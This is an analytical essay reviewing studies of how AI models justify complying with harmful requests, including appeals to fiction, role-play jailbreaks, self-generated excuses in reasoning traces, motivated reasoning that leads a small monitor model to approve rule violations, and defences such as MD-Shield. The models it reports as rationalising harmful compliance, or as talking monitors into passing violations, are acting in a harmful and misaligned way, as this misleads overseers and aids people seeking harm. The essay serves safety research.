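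About 86% of the models' answers were at the top two stages of moral reasoning, where the paper puts roughly 20% of human adults. Stage 4, the level of law and social order, accounts for about half of adults but only 10% of the answers. Asking a model to reason step by step or to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

Most models made choices that broadly matched their reasons, but Kasat and colleagues found that some gave high-minded explanations while making choices the researchers considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models. The researchers call the general pattern "moral ventriloquism" and suspect that post-training taught the models to talk this way.

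The mismatch between explanation and choice is relevant here because an excuse could also sound respectable but have little connection to what the model does. It is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than decisions. A person at any stage can conclude that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't, so a choice has no obvious stage to compare with the explanation's.

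The evidence about where the style came from is also thin. General-purpose models used a richer moral vocabulary than a model tuned for coding, which fits the idea that post-training produced the style, but the type of training had no significant overall effect on the stage scores. Kasat and colleagues describe the link as correlational. They tested no models straight out of pre-training, so the style could have come from human writing about ethics, which is also full of rights and principles. They also made no harmful requests, so no model had to justify complying with one.

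### Poor villains

The main evidence against a blanket licence is still that models portrayed villains poorly in *Too Good to be Bad*. The paper's benchmark, Moral RolePlay, has 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. Models received a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Other language models then deducted points for anything out of character.

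The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The models often replaced cunning with shouting. In one scene, two ancient and calculating rulers confront each other outside a tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6, which had the best score for villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Letting models reason before they wrote did not help.

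The scores suggest that a model keeps the assistant's manners when it plays a character, rather than simply becoming whatever character the prompt describes. But they do not show that the models thought villainy was off limits. The models took the parts and played them badly, and a writer who believes villains are permissible can still write them badly. Most of the decline comes between flawed heroes and egoists, and scores fall only another 0.09 points from egoists to villains. If harm were the obstacle, that second drop should have been larger. A habit of being pleasant and forthcoming would fit these numbers better, because it would get in the way of portraying any selfish person.

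*Too Good to be Bad* blames safety training, partly because the average penalties were larger for negative traits than for positive ones (3.41 against 3.16). But individual traits don't all follow this pattern. Loyalty in paragons drew a penalty of 3.43, slightly more than cruelty or manipulation in villains. Some violent characters also scored well, including Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*. The study did not compare the same model before and after safety training, which would test the explanation directly.

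### The experiment that would separate the sources

None of these studies shows where fictional licence comes from, because none tracks a norm about fiction through the stages of a model's training. Anthropic's experiment started from a pre-trained model but was about cheating. The other three tested finished models, in which the effects of human text, developers' rules and rewards are already mixed.

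One way to separate the possible sources of the norm is to compare checkpoints (saved copies) of one model: the base model, the model after it has learned from examples of good answers, and the model after reinforcement learning. Open models such as OLMo-3 make this possible. To measure what the base model treats as acceptable, experimenters could give it the start of a document in which a school or a website moderator reviews a piece of writing, then compare the probability of a verdict that the author did wrong with that of a verdict that he didn't. Counting refusals would not work for the base model, because it may fail to refuse for reasons unrelated to fiction.

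The writing under review would come in four versions: a forged note by itself, a scene in which Tom forges a note that the reader never sees, the same scene with the full text of the note, and the note surrounded by ordinary text of the same length that tells no story. The last version is needed because a change of format can affect a model even when the new format contains no justification, as the choice prompt in DeflectBench shows.

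If pre-training taught the norm as people hold it, the base model should already excuse the scene without the usable note and judge the scene with it more strictly. If developers taught it, the model should distinguish the two scenes only weakly at first, and more clearly once training includes the developers' examples of acceptable creative work. If rewards for finishing tasks produced the excuse, it should become more common in traces as reinforcement learning continues, appear as often with the usable note as without it, and occur alongside other convenient reasons.

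Testing a recent base model might give a misleading answer about where the norm came from, because the model's training text may include chatbot conversations, discussions of jailbreaks and the developers' published rules. The model could have learned OpenAI's policy on fiction from web pages about it. Experimenters would need to filter such material out of the training text or use text from before chatbots became common.

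The other approach is to change the training text. Researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same general material, then train one copy further on documents in which people routinely hold authors responsible for what their characters do. Both copies would get the same post-training. If the copy trained on the extra documents was less willing to write Tom's note, those documents would have caused the difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught their model about cheating by adding documents to its training, so the method is practical.

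Showing that text can teach a model a norm about fiction would not show that ordinary text did. To test that, researchers would have to remove the norm from the training data and see whether the excuse disappeared. They could filter out explicit discussions of authors and blame fairly easily, but much of the norm is implicit in how people write and review fiction. Removing all of that would make the model worse at writing stories, so it might fail to produce a convincing note for reasons unrelated to blame.

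## Do the traces of jailbroken models say "it is only a story"?

Some do, but not many. Two studies from 2026 coded the reasoning traces of models responding to harmful requests, which is the kind of evidence the second claim of the hypothesis needs. When a model plays a villain, its trace usually contains an argument that the character would do what the user wants, and seldom an argument that the harm doesn't count because the scene is fictional. When a weakly protected model answers a harmful question, the answer often begins within the first few sentences of the trace, with no excuse before it. Both results depend heavily on which traces the researchers chose and how they classified the sentences.

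### Heroes refuse, villains comply

*Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses Bandura's theory of moral disengagement to explain why role-play gets models to comply. Its benchmark, MD-Trace, sorts 80 characters into the four moral levels of Moral RolePlay, the benchmark from *Too Good to be Bad*. For example, Superman is a paragon, Iron Man is good but flawed, Han Solo is an egoist and Voldemort is a villain. Each character has five scenarios, for a total of 400 cases. The harmful tasks are adapted from a collection of persuasive jailbreaks.

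Eight models received the tasks in three forms: alone, with a character to play, and rewritten by a helper model as a scene that suited the character but kept the harmful goal. The table shows how often each model complied with the tasks alone and with the rewritten scenes.

| Model | Task alone | Paragon | Good but flawed | Egoist | Villain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | 21.0% | 33.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
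| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.1% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| CoSER-8B | 3.9% | 12.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Doubao-1.5-pro-Character | 61.8% | 25.0% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.7% | 18.5% | 35.4% | 76.1% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.9% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 14.0% | 27.3% | 70.7% | 73.5% |

Averaged over the eight models, compliance was 39.5% for the task alone, 16.3% when the character was a paragon, and 63.5% when it was a villain. Two models fit this pattern only partly. CoSER-8B, which is built for role-play, complied more often as a paragon than with no character. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied in any condition, and complied less often as a villain than with the task alone.

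The villains might have received easier tasks, so Qin and colleagues ran two checks on Qwen3-32B. With no character to play, the model complied with 60% of both the paragons' tasks and the villains' tasks. When the researchers swapped the tasks, it complied with 18% of the villains' tasks when playing a paragon and 59% of the paragons' tasks when playing a villain.

These results are hard to explain by a simple fictional licence, in which the model treats fiction as permission to comply. Scenes about Superman and Voldemort are equally fictional, so compliance should have risen in both. Instead, it depended on the character, which fits the rival account that the model does what its character would do. The licence may play no part in Superman's scenes, since he would refuse anyway. But it would then explain only the rise in compliance with villains, while the role also explains the fall with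 characters like Superman.

The character doesn't have to be evil for compliance to rise. The largest increase in average compliance, from 25.7% to 64.0%, comes between flawed heroes and egoists. In *Too Good to be Bad*, the quality of the models' acting also dropped most sharply between these two types.

Rewriting the task as a scene made the role matter more for some models. CoSER-8B's compliance rate rose from 3% to 40% when it played a villain, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 40% to 16% when it played a paragon.

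### Staying in character

Four of the eight models show their reasoning: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. Qin and colleagues adapted Bandura's mechanisms to role-play and had another language model judge which ones appeared in each trace. The table gives the range across the four models for the rewritten villain scenes.

| Bandura's mechanism | Role-play version | Share of villain traces |
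|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The model must comply to stay faithful to the character | 17.2–93.9% |
| Euphemistic labelling | The act is "creative writing" or a thought experiment | 0–6.1% |
| Advantageous comparison | None given | 0% |
| Displacement of responsibility | The model is only following the prompt or carrying out the scenario | 0% |
| Diffusion of responsibility | The model only provides information | 0% |
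| Disregard of consequences | The harm is irrelevant because the scene is fictional | 1.0–8.1% |
| Dehumanisation | A cold or cynical tone makes the harm seem trivial | 0–5.0% |
| Attribution of blame | None given | 0–2.0% |

"It is only a story" counts as disregard of consequences, which the judge found in 8.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's villain traces, 6.0% of Qwen3-32B's, 3.1% of Qwen3-8B's and 1.0% of GPT-OSS-20B's. Calling the act creative writing also appeals to fiction, so euphemistic labelling should arguably count too. Even if no trace contained both, the two categories together would cover only 14.2% of DeepSeek-V3.2's traces, and less for the other three models. The argument about staying in character appeared in about nine out of ten traces from every model except GPT-OSS-20B.

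The set-up may have kept mentions of fiction low. The helper model was instructed to write an immersive scene and not to mention that the speaker was a user. A model reasoning from inside such a scene has little reason to say that the scene is invented. The pupil who wants Tom's forged note stays outside the story and asks the model to write it, and traces responding to such requests might mention fiction more often.

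The zero for displacement of responsibility is harder to interpret. The judge's instructions, as printed in the paper, cover four points: whether the trace recognises the harm, argues for staying faithful to the character, dismisses the harm as fictional, and has a cold tone. They don't mention displaced responsibility. They also don't mention euphemism or blaming the victim, yet the paper reports some cases of both, so the judge may have had a fuller version. It is therefore unclear whether the judge checked for displacement at all.

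### Is loyalty to a villain a moral justification?

Qin and colleagues conclude that moral justification is the main mechanism behind role-play jailbreaks. Moral justification requires a worthy cause, and staying faithful to Voldemort is a weak one. Appealing to faithfulness might be closer to displacement of responsibility, since it treats the act as the character's. A model that works out how Voldemort would respond could also simply be planning a performance, not making an excuse.

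The judge must check whether the model argues that it has to comply, which is more than planning a performance. But under the judge's instructions, implicit arguments count too, so it could read a plan as a justification.

Two of the researchers labelled 200 cases from five models and agreed on the mechanisms 97% of the time. A second judge model found the staying-in-character argument in 40.8% of 400 cases, compared with 41.2% for the first. These results suggest that different readers apply the definition in the same way, but they could do so even if the definition had little to do with Bandura's work. Several mechanisms almost never occur, so much of the 97% agreement could come from both researchers marking them absent.

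A better check would be to apply the same label to harmless scenes. If a model playing Voldemort orders dinner and the judge still finds an argument for staying faithful to the character, the label detects role-play rather than moral disengagement.

### Knowing and doing

The title *Knowing-but-Doing* refers to traces in which the model recognises that a request is harmful and then complies. Chowdhury and colleagues cite this finding as background to their work on how models can recognise harm without refusing. Qin and colleagues treat the argument about staying in character as the step that leads from recognising harm to complying.

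Their percentages cover every villain case, including those the model refused, so they give a minimum for how often a model made the argument and still refused. In Qwen3-8B, 93.9% of the traces contained the argument but only 73.5% of the cases ended in compliance, so at least 20% contained the argument and ended in refusal. In GPT-OSS-20B the figures were 17.2% and 4.0%, so at least three-quarters of the traces with the argument ended in refusal. The model that Yong and Bach retrained also often wrote an excuse and then gave a safe answer.

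Compliance doesn't always come with recognition of harm. The judge found such recognition in 54.1% of Qwen3-8B's villain traces, but the model complied in 73.5% of cases, so in at least 19% of cases it complied with no recorded recognition of harm. "Knowing but doing" therefore describes only some of the compliance. In the rest, the model may not have recognized the harm, or may have recognized it without writing that in the trace.

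Qin and colleagues also tested whether the traces were merely explanations written after the fact. They asked a separate judge to predict from the trace alone whether the model would comply. The judge was right 93.5% of the time, and the researchers take this as a sign that the traces contain information relevant to the decision.

The traces of jailbroken models probably do contain the excuse "it is only a story", but this doesn't show that the excuse affected the decision. A trace that has already begun drafting the harmful answer is easy to classify, whether or not it contains an excuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that models often encode the decision early in their reasoning. If so, much of the later reasoning could predict the answer without having influenced it.

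### Training a model to reject the argument

If the argument about staying in character leads models to comply, teaching a model to reject it should reduce compliance. Qin and colleagues tried this with a defence called MD-Shield. They generated reasoning in which a character is tempted to comply to stay consistent, checks whether the answer could cause real harm, decides that consistency is a bad reason to comply, and refuses in its own voice. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 180 of these examples, plus ordinary role-play so that the model would keep its general ability to converse.

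Compliance fell from 25.8% to 8.6% on cases the model had not seen in training, and from 7.8% to 4.4% on characters it had not seen. It also fell on jailbreaks from outside the benchmark, from 40.7% to 6.0% on a set of persuasive prompts and from 14.2% to 4.8% on prompts collected from real users. A simpler defence, which only adds a short safety reminder to the start of the reasoning, did not help. Compliance on the unseen cases was 33.0% with that defence.

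MD-Shield's results are weaker evidence for the theory than they appear, because every training example both rejects the argument and ends in a refusal. Training on the refusals alone might have worked as well. Another model, RealSafe-R1, was trained on 15,000 examples of general safety reasoning and complied less often than MD-Shield in four of the five tests. MD-Shield did better on the role-play part of SORRY-Bench, where it complied 2.3% of the time and RealSafe-R1 complied 5.2% of the time.

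MD-Shield's clearer advantage is that it stays in character when it refuses. The researchers scored how well each model did this from 0 to 1. On SORRY-Bench, MD-Shield scored 0.91 and RealSafe-R1 0.70. STAR-1, another safety-trained model, refused about as often as MD-Shield but scored only 0.43. A model playing a villain can evidently refuse to help without dropping the role, which is useful for companies that run role-play products. To find out whether rejecting the argument has any effect, the researchers would need to train another copy of Qwen3-8B on the same refusals with that part of the reasoning removed.

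### Excuses in 1,018 harmful traces

*HarmThoughts* covers a much wider range of requests and doesn't focus on role-play. Its traces come from a dataset that Li, Wang and colleagues built in *ReasoningShield* (2025) to train tools that detect unsafe reasoning. Li and colleagues collected plain harmful questions and adversarial prompts and ran them on four open models: OpenThinker-7B, DeepSeek-R1-8B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and QwQ-32B. These models have fairly weak safety training and often complied without any special trick, so "jailbroken" describes them only loosely. Many of the prompts also contain no fictional frame.

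*HarmThoughts* split 1,018 traces that Li and colleagues had labelled harmful or partly harmful into 56,931 sentences, and gave each sentence one of 16 labels for what it does in the trace. Five of the labels cover sentences that disable safety or make compliance easier. These labels came from reading traces, not from Bandura, so the last column below gives only one possible match.

| Label | What the sentence does | Number | Nearest mechanism in Bandura |
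|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal Suppression | Recognises a reason to refuse and overrides it | 296 | Depends on the reason it gives |
| Constraint Reframing | Recasts the request as acceptable, for instance as fictional, hypothetical or educational | 660 | Euphemistic labelling or disregard of consequences |
| Performative Safety | Adds a warning but still provides the harmful content | 678 | None |
| Intent Rationalization | Settles on a harmless motive for the user and uses it as a reason to help | 780 | Moral justification, if the motive is a good cause |
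| Persona Adoption | Takes on a role that sets the usual limits aside | 406 | Displacement of responsibility, if the character gets the blame |

The match is loose because Bandura's mechanisms describe what people tell themselves about an act, while these trace labels describe how a model avoids refusing. Intent Rationalization is mostly a guess about who is asking. Refusal Suppression can occur with any excuse or with none, since a model may note that it should refuse and then continue without giving a reason.

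Persona Adoption is the label closest to Qin and colleagues' argument about staying in character, which they classify as moral justification, so the same sentence could count as two different mechanisms depending on who matches the labels. None of the 16 labels covers a model holding the user responsible for the result, so *HarmThoughts* can't show how common that form of displacement is. The zero in *Knowing-but-Doing* doesn't settle the question either.

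The five labels add up to 2,820 sentences, or 4.95% of the total. Appeals to fiction are only part of one label, Constraint Reframing, which accounts for 1.16% of the total. In about 60% of all sentences, the model carries out the harmful task by planning it, supplying information, checking facts or solving practical problems.

Excuses may be more common than the 5% figure suggests. An average trace has 56 sentences, of which 2.8 carry one of the five labels. A model needs only one sentence to justify itself, so every trace could contain an excuse. There are only 660 Constraint Reframing sentences across 1,018 traces, so at least 358 traces (35%) contain none. The true share is probably higher, because some traces will contain several.

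### Where the harm begins

*HarmThoughts* also examines the five sentences before the first one in each trace that carries out the harmful task. Twelve traces had no such sentence. In 70% of the remaining 1,006, the five sentences contained no excuse, no warning and no other safety language. The paper calls these transitions "direct". An excuse or another enabling move appeared in about 25% of DeepSeek-R1-8B's traces and 16% of OpenThinker-7B's.

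This seems to count against the second claim, and against the idea that a model must justify complying before it does so, but the measure depends on where the harm begins, and the labels put that point very early. In all five labelled traces that the paper prints, they mark the harmful work as starting at the second, third or fourth sentence. In one trace, the marked sentence says that the model will think step by step. In another, it says that sexually transmitted diseases can be serious. This leaves at most three earlier sentences in which to look for an excuse, and all five traces count as direct.

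One of the five traces contains an appeal to fiction. When asked for a telephone scam script, QwQ-32B began planning it in the third sentence of its reasoning. In sentence 32 it wrote that the script should clearly be "a fictional example for educational purposes", and in sentence 33 that the user might be a writer or a trainer. These sentences came too late to explain why the model started on the script, but they came before the final answer, so they could still have affected whether the model provided it.

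The 70% therefore shows that these models usually start work without an excuse nearby, but not how many finish without one. A more useful count would cover the whole trace up to the final answer and record whether any excuse came before or after the first material someone could use to do harm.

The sentence count is also rough. One of the printed traces has a single "sentence" of several hundred words that gets one label, so five sentences can take up a few lines or a few pages.

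### The missing refusals

*HarmThoughts* includes only harmful and partly harmful traces, so it can't show whether models make the excuse more often when they comply than when they refuse, which the second claim requires. It draws on a part of Li and colleagues' dataset that has 4,358 traces, and it leaves out the 2,341 that were safe. Some of those answer harmless questions, but in the rest a model refused a harmful request, and these refusals would have made a natural comparison group.

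*Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka, 2025) is the nearest substitute. It labels 52,473 sentences from four open reasoning models responding to about 500 harmful prompts. Most of the answers were safe, with a median harmfulness score of 0.008 on a scale where higher means worse. One of the 20 labels, for attempts to find a harmless reading of the prompt, applied to 1,385 sentences, or 2.6%. In *HarmThoughts*, the two closest labels, Constraint Reframing and Intent Rationalization, together make up 2.5%.

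The two sets of labels don't quite mean the same thing, so we can't conclude from them that models are about as likely to look for an innocent reading when they mostly refuse as when they comply. A model that looks for a harmless reading may go on to answer a safer question, and Chacón Menke and colleagues label such sentences as safety-oriented behaviour. *HarmThoughts* counts a sentence as Intent Rationalization only if it moves toward compliance. A sentence such as "perhaps the pupil is writing a novel" could therefore count as caution in one dataset and as an excuse in the other.

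*HarmThoughts* is a problematic basis for linking excuses with compliance because some of its definitions include the outcome. A remark that an activity is illegal counts as Risk Acknowledgement if the model then refuses, and as Performative Safety if it goes on to help, so a link between Performative Safety and compliance would be true by definition. The definition of Intent Rationalization calls it motivated reasoning, which assumes that the model leaned towards the conclusion before it had the reason. Researchers could keep the outcome from affecting the labels by having the labeller read each sentence without seeing what came after it.

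One model can comply with harmful requests about as often as another while making far fewer excuses. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of GPT-OSS-20B to follow a set of five rules, including one against helping with serious harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward these versions and the original model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. By the end, the versions with rules gave harmful answers to 85–91% of such requests and the original to 92%. Reasoning that the rules didn't apply preceded 92% of the harmful answers from the versions with rules, but only 34% of those from the original. The original often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem and gave no justification.

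This fits one part of Bandura's theory well, since only someone who holds a standard needs a way around it. But Khursheed and colleagues taught the rules partly through examples of reasoning that discussed them, so the models may simply have learned to mention them. Either way, compliance did not require an excuse. Most of the arguments had nothing to do with stories. In the example that gave the paper its title, a model reasoned that an improvised blade was only a small weapon.

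### Fiction in the same box as education

None of these studies counts fictional excuses separately. Constraint Reframing groups "fictional" with "educational", "hypothetical", "academic" and "theoretical", although these are different excuses. Someone who calls a forged note educational admits that it is real but claims that it does some good, while someone who calls it part of a story claims that nobody is really forging anything. Khursheed and colleagues' "hypothetical" label also mixes fictional, theoretical and academic excuses, but it covers only traces in which the model uses the frame as a reason for answering, not those in which it merely notes how the request is phrased.

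Some fictional excuses also fall outside Constraint Reframing. *HarmThoughts* illustrates Refusal Suppression with a sentence in which a model decides that sexual details may be "okay as long as it's within the constraints of a story". A count of Constraint Reframing alone would miss this sentence, even though it plainly treats fiction as permission. When Yong and Bach sorted traces by hand, they did separate fictional scenarios from hypothetical and educational ones, and fiction was not among the most common types of excuse they found.

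Labelling errors matter more for rare sentences like these. People labelled only 13 traces (691 sentences) in *HarmThoughts*, and they agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other). Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full dataset, using those traces as examples. *HarmThoughts* checked the model's labels by comparing their overall proportions with those in the human sample. The proportions were close, but a labeller could match them while mislabelling many individual sentences.

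Gemini 2.5 Pro, another strong model, received the same definitions and some examples and chose the same label as Claude for about 70% of the sentences. Its score fell to 0.56 out of 1 when rare labels counted as much as common ones. All five labels for disabling safety or enabling compliance are rare, so their counts are probably less reliable than readers might expect from a total of 56,931 sentences.

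A better study would use one label for fictional excuses and another for excuses that blame the user or a character. It would also include the refusals and test the same requests with and without a story around them. The labelling would not be expensive, since Claude's work on all 56,931 sentences cost $22.38.

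## Do models make the excuse when nobody offers it?

Some models make the excuse even when nobody offers it. When the pupil asks for a scene about Tom, the request already contains the excuse, so a model that mentions the story may only be repeating the prompt. A plain request for a forged note contains no story. If the model still supposes in its reasoning that the note is for a school play, the prompt can't fully explain why, and something in the model's training must have made that supposition likely.

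### Harmful answers after lessons in mathematics

Yong and Bach call this behaviour self-jailbreaking. They tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers had made these by further training Qwen, Llama and Phi models on mathematics, science or code, using worked examples, reinforcement learning or both.

The test used 313 plainly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreak added. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of them before the extra training and to between 60% and 95% after it. Both times, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a single useful detail, which is a low threshold.

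GPT-5 then searched the traces for excuses. Yong and Bach checked its results against 250 traces they had labelled by hand. About 94% of the traces it flagged contained an excuse, and it found 93% of the traces that contained one. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful answers followed a trace with at least one excuse, so even in the model that made the most excuses, roughly 40% came without one. Yong and Bach limited each trace to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and longer traces might have contained more excuses.

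The new training material does not seem to have taught the excuses directly. Three of the models belong to the s1.1 series, whose developers used only 1,000 worked examples for this training. Yong and Bach did not find "fiction", "hypothetical", "maybe the user" or other common phrases from the excuses in those examples. The models must have learned the elements of the excuses in earlier training.

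In more than 85% of the traces with an excuse, the model also recognised that the request was harmful or illegal. This figure is high partly because GPT-5's instructions defined an excuse as something a model writes when it clearly understands the harm. More convincing evidence comes from a separate test, in which Yong and Bach asked three of the reasoning models directly whether the same requests were safe. The models answered "unsafe" 95–99% of the time.

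### Six kinds of excuse

Yong and Bach sorted 100 of these traces by hand into six kinds of excuse. They also measured how much each kind changed two internal signals in s1.1-7B, the smallest model in its series. One signal tracks how inclined the model is to comply, and the other how harmful it takes the request to be. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

| Excuse | What the model supposes | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
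|---|---|---|---|
| Benign intent | The user has an innocent reason, such as testing a shop's security | +2.8 ± 0.7 | −4.1 ± 0.5 |
| Hypothetical situation | Nobody is really going to do this | +4.4 ± 0.9 | −3.5 ± 0.6 |
| Positive rationalisation | Answering could do some good | +3.2 ± 0.8 | −3.3 ± 0.4 |
| Legal speculation | The act may be legal where the user lives | +2.6 ± 0.9 | −1.9 ± 0.3 |
| Educational purposes | The answer is for learning | +3.5 ± 0.7 | −3.1 ± 0.5 |
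| Fictional scenario | The answer is for a story or a game | +2.9 ± 1.0 | −3.0 ± 0.6 |

Fiction's effect on both signals is close to the average. A sentence about a story lowered perceived harmfulness more than a guess about foreign law did, but its effect on compliance was about the same. If models had learned an especially strong licence for stories, the sentence about a story should have moved both signals further.

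None of the six kinds displaces responsibility onto the user or a character.

One trace shows that a model can suppose a request is for a story without settling on that as its reason for helping. Asked for help with a website promoting racial hatred, the model first considered a mock site for education, then noted that the request seemed to be for a real one. It next supposed that the user was curious or that "maybe it's for a story or something". A few sentences later it supposed that the user was a content creator or a student of extremism, and then that the site might be satire. The final answer called such a site illegal and unethical, then gave steps for building a "mock" version.

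### What an excuse changes inside the model

To find the compliance signal, Yong and Bach gave Qwen, the model s1.1-7B was made from, pairs of opposite instructions, such as to always help and to always decline. They asked it the same questions under both, including harmless but alarming-sounding ones like how to kill a Python process. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two conditions gives a direction, *v*, at each layer. They found a direction for perceived harmfulness in the same way, with instructions to classify every request as harmful or every request as safe.

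At the end of a sentence in a trace, they took the activation *h* at each layer and calculated how far it pointed along that layer's direction, *v*. The score is (*h* · *v*) / ‖*V*‖, where *V* joins the directions from all the layers. Dividing by the length of *V* makes the layers comparable.

On the harmful requests, s1.1-7B already had a strongly positive compliance score at the last word of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning, while the original Qwen model's score there was strongly negative. An excuse in the reasoning that followed can't have caused that leaning toward compliance. Yong and Bach therefore suggest that the extra training made s1.1-7B more compliant in general, and that the model then plays down the harm in order to comply.

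They also tested whether the excuse has any further effect. Whenever s1.1-7B wrote one, they stopped it and had it rewrite that sentence until the new version contained no excuse, leaving everything before the sentence unchanged. Across 102 cases, the excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacement sentences lowered compliance by 0.2 and raised perceived harmfulness by 0.1.

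This is good evidence that the excuse affects the model's internal state, but the comparison does not include how often the model went on to refuse after the replacement sentence, which is the subject of the hypothesis's third claim. The compliance direction also comes from text in which a model is complying, so a sentence that leans towards helping might score highly partly because of its wording.

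### Fifty examples of safety reasoning

A small amount of safety training removes most of the harmful answers. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model, adding 50 safety examples to the 1,000 science and mathematics problems. In each example, a model identifies the kind of harmful request, recalls the relevant policy and refuses. The rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and the model did as well on science and mathematics as before. The same method lowered a Llama model's rate from 81.7% to 8.1%.

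The training worked less well when requests came with jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that use thousands of tactics, the retrained Qwen model still gave harmful answers 19.7% of the time and the Llama model 24.6%. Training on all 1,000 available safety examples lowered the Llama rate only to 21.4%. A model can evidently learn to reject or ignore its own excuses and still be vulnerable to those a user supplies. Yong and Bach conclude that such training needs to include adversarial prompts.

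The retrained model's compliance score dropped, even though excuses still preceded many of its safe answers. This suggests the model's general leaning toward compliance matters more than whether an excuse appears. But some of those excuses may be ordinary deliberation, which a careful person might also go through before refusing. In the one example that Yong and Bach print, a user asks the model for a computer virus. The model considers explaining the history of such viruses instead, remarks that the user may be curious or studying, and refuses.

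### Training first, principles afterwards

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, set out more deliberately to elicit excuses. They studied motivated reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on what it would permit as well as on the evidence. They trained a model to behave in one way, then gave it written principles that had been absent during training and required the opposite.

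Five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, each learned a different behaviour. One learned to comply with harmful requests, using 300 prompts from a benchmark called HarmBench. The other four involved nothing harmful. Two used 288 choices between a safe option and a risky one, and one learned to recommend the safe option while the other learned to recommend the risky one. The last two used 299 choices between a reward now and a larger reward later, and one learned to favour the immediate reward while the other learned to favour the later one.

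Training went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, each with a reasoning trace.
2. A grader scored them. For the harmful requests, another copy of Llama rated compliance from 1 to 10. For the choices, an answer scored 1 if it recommended the desired option and 0 if it didn't.
3. Training made the best of the 16 answers more likely and the worst less likely.
4. The model repeated the whole process ten times, with new answers each time.

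The quality of the arguments in the trace did not affect the grade. Howe and Carroll then tested each model on about 60 prompts it had not seen, with the opposing principles added. For example, a model trained to prefer immediate rewards might be told to choose whatever brought the greatest long-term benefit.

As training progressed, all five models followed the principles less often and their reasoning became more strained. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger model from Google, rated each trace from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the ratings rose in every setting. One of the researchers rated 50 traces on the same scale, giving the same rating as Gemini on 27 and coming within one point on 46. In one trace, the model argued that writing a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism.

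The safe and risky choices are the most useful part of the experiment for this question. A model trained towards caution generated arguments that principles favouring risk supported the safe option, and a model trained towards risk did the reverse. In each case, the justification followed what training had rewarded. Human writing contains arguments for both options, but no single norm about risk could have produced both results.

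The prompts encouraged this to some extent. For the four kinds of choice, Howe and Carroll told the model to state what it thought was the right answer before working through the principles, which is nearly the same as asking for a justification after the fact. They also tried telling the models simply to follow the principles. The models then obeyed more often, but in most settings they still obeyed less as training went on. For the harmful requests, the principles included considering the intent behind the request, so a kind guess about the user was partly prompted.

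Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, with one small model. They doubt that any leading developer would train a model entirely on data that conflicts with its principles. It is an open question whether a small proportion of such data would have a similar effect.

### When a monitor believes the excuse

Developers use monitors, often smaller and cheaper models, to check what another model writes. Howe and Carroll asked the original Llama 3 8B Instruct to judge whether each answer obeyed the principles. It judged every case twice, once seeing only the answer and once seeing the reasoning as well. Sometimes it correctly reported a violation when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning.

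The number of such cases rose during training in all five settings. Part of the rise could be because the trained models broke the principles more often, which gave the monitor more violations to miss. A rate per violation would be more informative than a count. It would also help to know how often the trace instead alerted the monitor to a violation it would otherwise have missed.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was much harder to fool, making at most two mistakes of this kind in 60 cases at any stage of training. In one of them, the principles called for long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate reward, partly on the grounds that it might not need the larger one in a year, and Gemini accepted this. Howe and Carroll argue that using a large monitor for everything would cost too much, and that a small monitor has no reason to pass a case to a larger one once the trace has persuaded it.

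A trace can mislead a monitor in this way and still be faithful, because the bad argument may be what produced the answer. Making traces more faithful would therefore make the bad argument easier to find, but it would not solve the problem.

### Reasoning that takes the easy way out

Yong and Bach mention an earlier finding that reasoning models become much safer when researchers prevent them from thinking before they answer. Their explanation is that a model with no reasoning trace has nowhere to write an excuse. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Qwen3 models, which let users switch reasoning on or off, but they explain it differently. The table shows how often each model gave a clearly harmful answer to a harmful request.

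| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.1% | 7.4% |

With reasoning off, the place where the model's reasoning would go is empty. Yan and colleagues found that when Qwen3-4B faces a harmful request, certain attention heads, which control what earlier text the model draws on, focus on this empty space. Disabling those heads weakened the model's internal refusal signal more than disabling randomly chosen ones. On this account, part of the mechanism for refusing depends on the empty space, and filling it with reasoning interferes with that mechanism even if the reasoning contains no excuse.

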